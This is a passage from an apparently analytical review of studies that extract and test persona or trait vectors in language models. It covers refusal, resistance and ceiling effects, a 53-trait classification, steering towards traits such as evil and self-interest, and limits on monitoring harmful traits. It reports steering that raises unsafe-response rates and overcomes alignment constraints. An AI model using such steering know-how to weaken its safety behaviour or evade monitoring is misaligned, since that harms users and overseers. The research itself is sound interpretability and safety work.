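Whether the pipeline gives a usable vector also depends on how the prompt is worded. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended not to answer for negative traits when the prompt named only the trait, so they added a fictional character to each prompt. With this change, 385 of their 414 trait scales gave a vector. The other 29 had too few valid scenarios or too few strong responses at one or both ends of the scale. All three ways of phrasing the prompt worked for only 220 traits, which suggests that many of the 385 vectors depended on the phrasing.

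A model that refuses only some of the time will probably refuse the worst requests and answer the mild ones, so the responses that pass the filter will be mild. The resulting "evil" vector might mostly represent petty dishonesty, and the number of responses that passed would not reveal this.

### Traits the model already shows

Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards ten personality traits. Four of them show how differently vectors from the same pipeline can behave:

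| Trait | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The vector for "dependable" seems to work, but adding it leaves the score unchanged, apparently because the trait has no room to rise. Subtracting it lowers the score by almost 25 points. That drop is unlikely to come from general damage to the text, because adding the vector moves the activations just as far without changing the score. Testing only positive coefficients would therefore make the vector look ineffective.

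A ceiling on the trait score is a problem with the test rather than the extraction. Researchers can avoid it by steering with negative coefficients, or by using a system prompt that discourages the trait so the score starts lower.

### Traits that resist steering

The score for "self-interested" starts low enough to rise a lot, but steering with a coefficient of 2 raises it only to 20.8. Two other judges gave nearly the same scores, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result. Feng and colleagues attribute the small increase to safety training, which they say conflicts with this trait.

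The result for "careless" makes this explanation less convincing. Carelessness also seems contrary to what developers want, and it started even lower, yet a coefficient of 1 raised it by 81 points. Feng and colleagues say that safety training doesn't directly target carelessness. That may be true, but without independent evidence of what the training targeted, the explanation is close to circular, because we would be inferring that it targeted a trait from the fact that the trait resists steering.

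The definition of "self-interested" is also fairly mild. It describes someone competitive, skeptical and direct who puts personal goals first. A chatbot asked for advice has few personal goals, so the questions may have given it little chance to show the trait. The steering coefficient may also have been too small. The score rose by 4.9 points for the first unit of steering and 8.2 for the second, so it was still rising faster when the test stopped. Knowing the vector's length and the number of positive responses used to compute it would help distinguish these explanations.

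The resistance also doesn't appear in every test. On PersonalityBench, Llama-3-8B scored 4.75 out of 5 when steered towards the same end of the agreeableness scale, there called "antagonistic". Feng and colleagues describe this as overcoming the model's alignment constraints. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, any of which could explain why only one showed resistance.

Feng and colleagues also measured how often the steered Qwen model gave unsafe responses to harmful requests. The rate was 25.3% without steering and 25.9% with the "self-interested" vector, and they attribute the small difference to the model's alignment. But any vector that barely changes the text would leave the rate about the same, whether or not alignment is the cause. The vector for "inventive", which sounds harmless, raised the rate to 29.8%, so resistance to an undesirable trait is weak evidence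 of how safe the model is under steering in general.

### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues turned these outcomes into a classification. For each trait, they computed two numbers:

B = average trait score without steering

Δ = average over layers of (score at coefficient 2.5 − score without steering)

They then sorted the traits into three classes:

| Class | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
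| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | B ≥ 70 | Δ ≤ 10 |
| Steerable | B < 70 | Δ ≥ 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | B < 70 | Δ ≤ 10, or no usable vector |

"Natural" covers the ceiling cases. "Intractable" combines refusal and resistance, although refusal leaves no vector and resistance leaves one that has little effect.

The 53 traits came from four domains. The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order:

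| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out evil, which would make a sixth intractable trait.

The two models differ mostly on generic traits, such as sarcasm and extraversion. Zeng and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b's training pushed it more strongly toward some dispositions and against others. They treat this comparison as exploratory because the models differ in size, family and training. gpt-oss-20b also judged its own responses.

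Some outside evidence suggests that, for the clinician traits, "natural" reflects what developers train models to do. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable. Six of these seven were the traits that were natural in both models. The seventh was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural.

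### Why all nine agentic traits came out natural

The nine agentic traits, such as resourceful, collaborative, autonomous and ethical, describe how a model carries out tasks. All were natural in both models, and steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these traits are part of the models' default way of working rather than separate dimensions of style.

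A simpler explanation lies in the questions. In the sample question for "opportunistic", a browsing task has stalled and the user has just uploaded a slide deck that answers many of the open questions. It ends, "How would you pivot?" The description defines the trait partly as pivoting when a better route appears, so almost any sensible answer would score highly.

The description of "opportunistic" also mentions a risk of cutting corners. If the judge had scored mainly for that, the trait would probably not have been natural alongside "ethical". The trait's class therefore depends on which part of the description the questions and the judge focus on.

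The models also only described what they would do, so the result doesn't show that they are resourceful when a tool actually fails.

### How firm the classes are

Humour shows that a natural trait may not have a working vector. Zeng and colleagues list it among the natural traits of gpt-oss-20b, but adding the humour vector lowered the humour score by an average of 27.4 points. One of the questions is "Tell me a joke," so a high starting score is unsurprising. That would limit how far the score could rise, but it doesn't explain the fall. The vector may have been poor, or strong steering may have ruined the jokes.

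Negative coefficients would help separate these cases, as they do for "dependable". Zeng and colleagues did not test them systematically, so we don't know how many of the 24 natural traits in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b have vectors that could suppress the trait.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the cutoffs. Moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten of the 53 traits per model, but moving the starting-score cutoff to 65 or 75 changed none. They describe the labels as a coarse partition rather than a precise verdict on each trait, which seems right. They kept individual response scores for only 22 traits, so most of the gains have no error bars.

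The classes do predict what happens when researchers add two vectors at once, although they weren't designed to. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of generic traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. All 40 consisted of two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcasm. The vectors in these pairs were slightly more similar than those in pairs that combined well, with an average cosine of 0.24 compared with 0.13, so they weren't simply cancelling out. A vector that is usable alone may therefore fail when combined with another, even one for a similar trait.

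### Predicting the class without steering

The screen that Zeng and colleagues propose for skipping steering sweeps also predicts a trait's class. It labels a trait natural if the unsteered model averages at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write positive examples, and steerable otherwise.

The screen matched the full sweep on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). Always guessing the most common class would have been right for 53% and 56% of traits, respectively.

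Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because the score without steering also helps define the classes. Under the stated rules, a trait that starts at 90 can't be steerable, whatever the sweep finds. The screen's real prediction is that steering will work on a trait that starts low and that the model doesn't refuse to show. In Qwen3-8B, 28 of the 32 traits it labelled steerable were steerable.

Zeng and colleagues labelled the other four natural in the full sweep, but these traits had scored below 70 in the screen, and the stated rules don't allow a natural trait to start below 70. Five traits in gpt-oss-20b have the same problem. Optimism in that model has the reverse problem, since it counts as steerable although it started at 76. Either they measured some starting scores twice and got different results, or they didn't apply the cutoffs strictly.

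The screen also can't detect resistance. "Self-interested" starts at 7.7 and the model evidently doesn't refuse to express it, so the screen would label it steerable. The researchers would find the resistance only when they ran the sweep.

The geometry of an extracted vector can also help predict the outcome. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 32 traits and found a rank correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual outcomes. They recommend it only as a supplement to the screen, since it requires extracting the vector first.

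### Models that can't write the trait

Refusal is mostly a problem with models that have learned to behave as assistants, while base models fail for other reasons. A base model may treat "You are a sycophantic assistant" as the opening of a document rather than as an instruction, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used descriptions of Alex instead. They also cut each continuation off after 64 tokens because base models haven't learned to end an answer.

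Rewriting the prompts lets the pipeline work on models that can't follow instructions, but the model still has to write intelligible text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the pipeline on 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens of training. In the earliest snapshots, the continuations were either incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the filter left nothing to average. The first vectors appeared at 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens), which matches the third snapshot.

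The model may have represented evil before that point, since an earlier snapshot that can't yet write a coherent sentence may still distinguish malicious text from kind text while reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such representations. They call the figure a lower bound on when the representation emerges, but it is an upper bound, because the representation had emerged by 0.22%.

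The snapshots also show only roughly when vectors became extractable. The previous snapshot tested was at 8.4 billion tokens, so vectors might have become extractable at any point between that one and the next. For the other model, Apertus-8B, the earliest vectors came at 1.4% of pretraining, but that was the first snapshot available, so they may have been extractable earlier.

Researchers could test for earlier representations by running each snapshot on responses that a later model generated, as Lu and colleagues did with the base version of Gemma 2. The snapshot would then not need to generate fluent text itself. However, this would show only how the snapshot represents a trait in text it is given, so researchers would still need to use steering to show that the direction affects the text it generates.

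The early vectors can steer the model. At 21 billion tokens, Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about Alex dealing with someone who keeps second-guessing his advice. Without steering, the model continued that he would give the person the benefit of the doubt. With the impoliteness vector, the continuation included "this is stupid" and scored 81.5 for impoliteness and 67.3 for coherence. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but the directions still changed a great deal later.

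The share of responses that pass the filter is also a poor predictor of how well the vector will work. Vectors from snapshots with low pass rates sometimes steered as strongly as those from later snapshots. In Apertus, few continuations were humorous until the final snapshots, yet steering towards humour worked better than in OLMo. In OLMo it had little effect even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour needs language skills that OLMo was still acquiring. They also steered OLMo towards humour with a coefficient of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other traits, which may partly explain the weak effect.

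### Can the pipeline extract any trait?

Anthropic claims that, in principle, a definition is enough to extract a vector for any trait. The success rate depends on what counts as success. Geng and colleagues, who required at least ten strong responses at each end of a trait scale, got a vector for 93% of their scales. Zeng and colleagues counted a trait as steerable if steering raised it substantially, and 53% of their traits met this standard in Qwen3-8B and 34% in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the remaining traits were natural, and some of those may have good vectors.

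The claim that a definition alone is enough is harder to defend. Geng and colleagues' success rate depended on character names, which they chose using millions of human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to rewrite every prompt for base models. These additions are modest, and language models did some of the work, but in both cases researchers first had to notice that the standard prompts weren't suitable.

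The success rates also come from traits that researchers chose, and they mostly chose traits that can appear in a single answer. Many traits, such as holding grudges or gradually losing interest, appear only over several exchanges, and the standard pipeline misses them because each response answers one question. Zeng and colleagues test patience with a child's question about whether 30 is bigger than 13, and both models are naturally patient by this measure. A harder test would have the child ask the same question for the tenth time.

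The pipeline probably fails more often for harmful traits, which developers have the most reason to monitor, because a model with strong safety training is more likely to refuse to demonstrate them. The evidence so far is limited to the evil trait in gpt-oss-20b and the negative traits in Qwen2.5-7B. If the pattern holds more widely, better safety training will make this kind of monitoring harder to set up.
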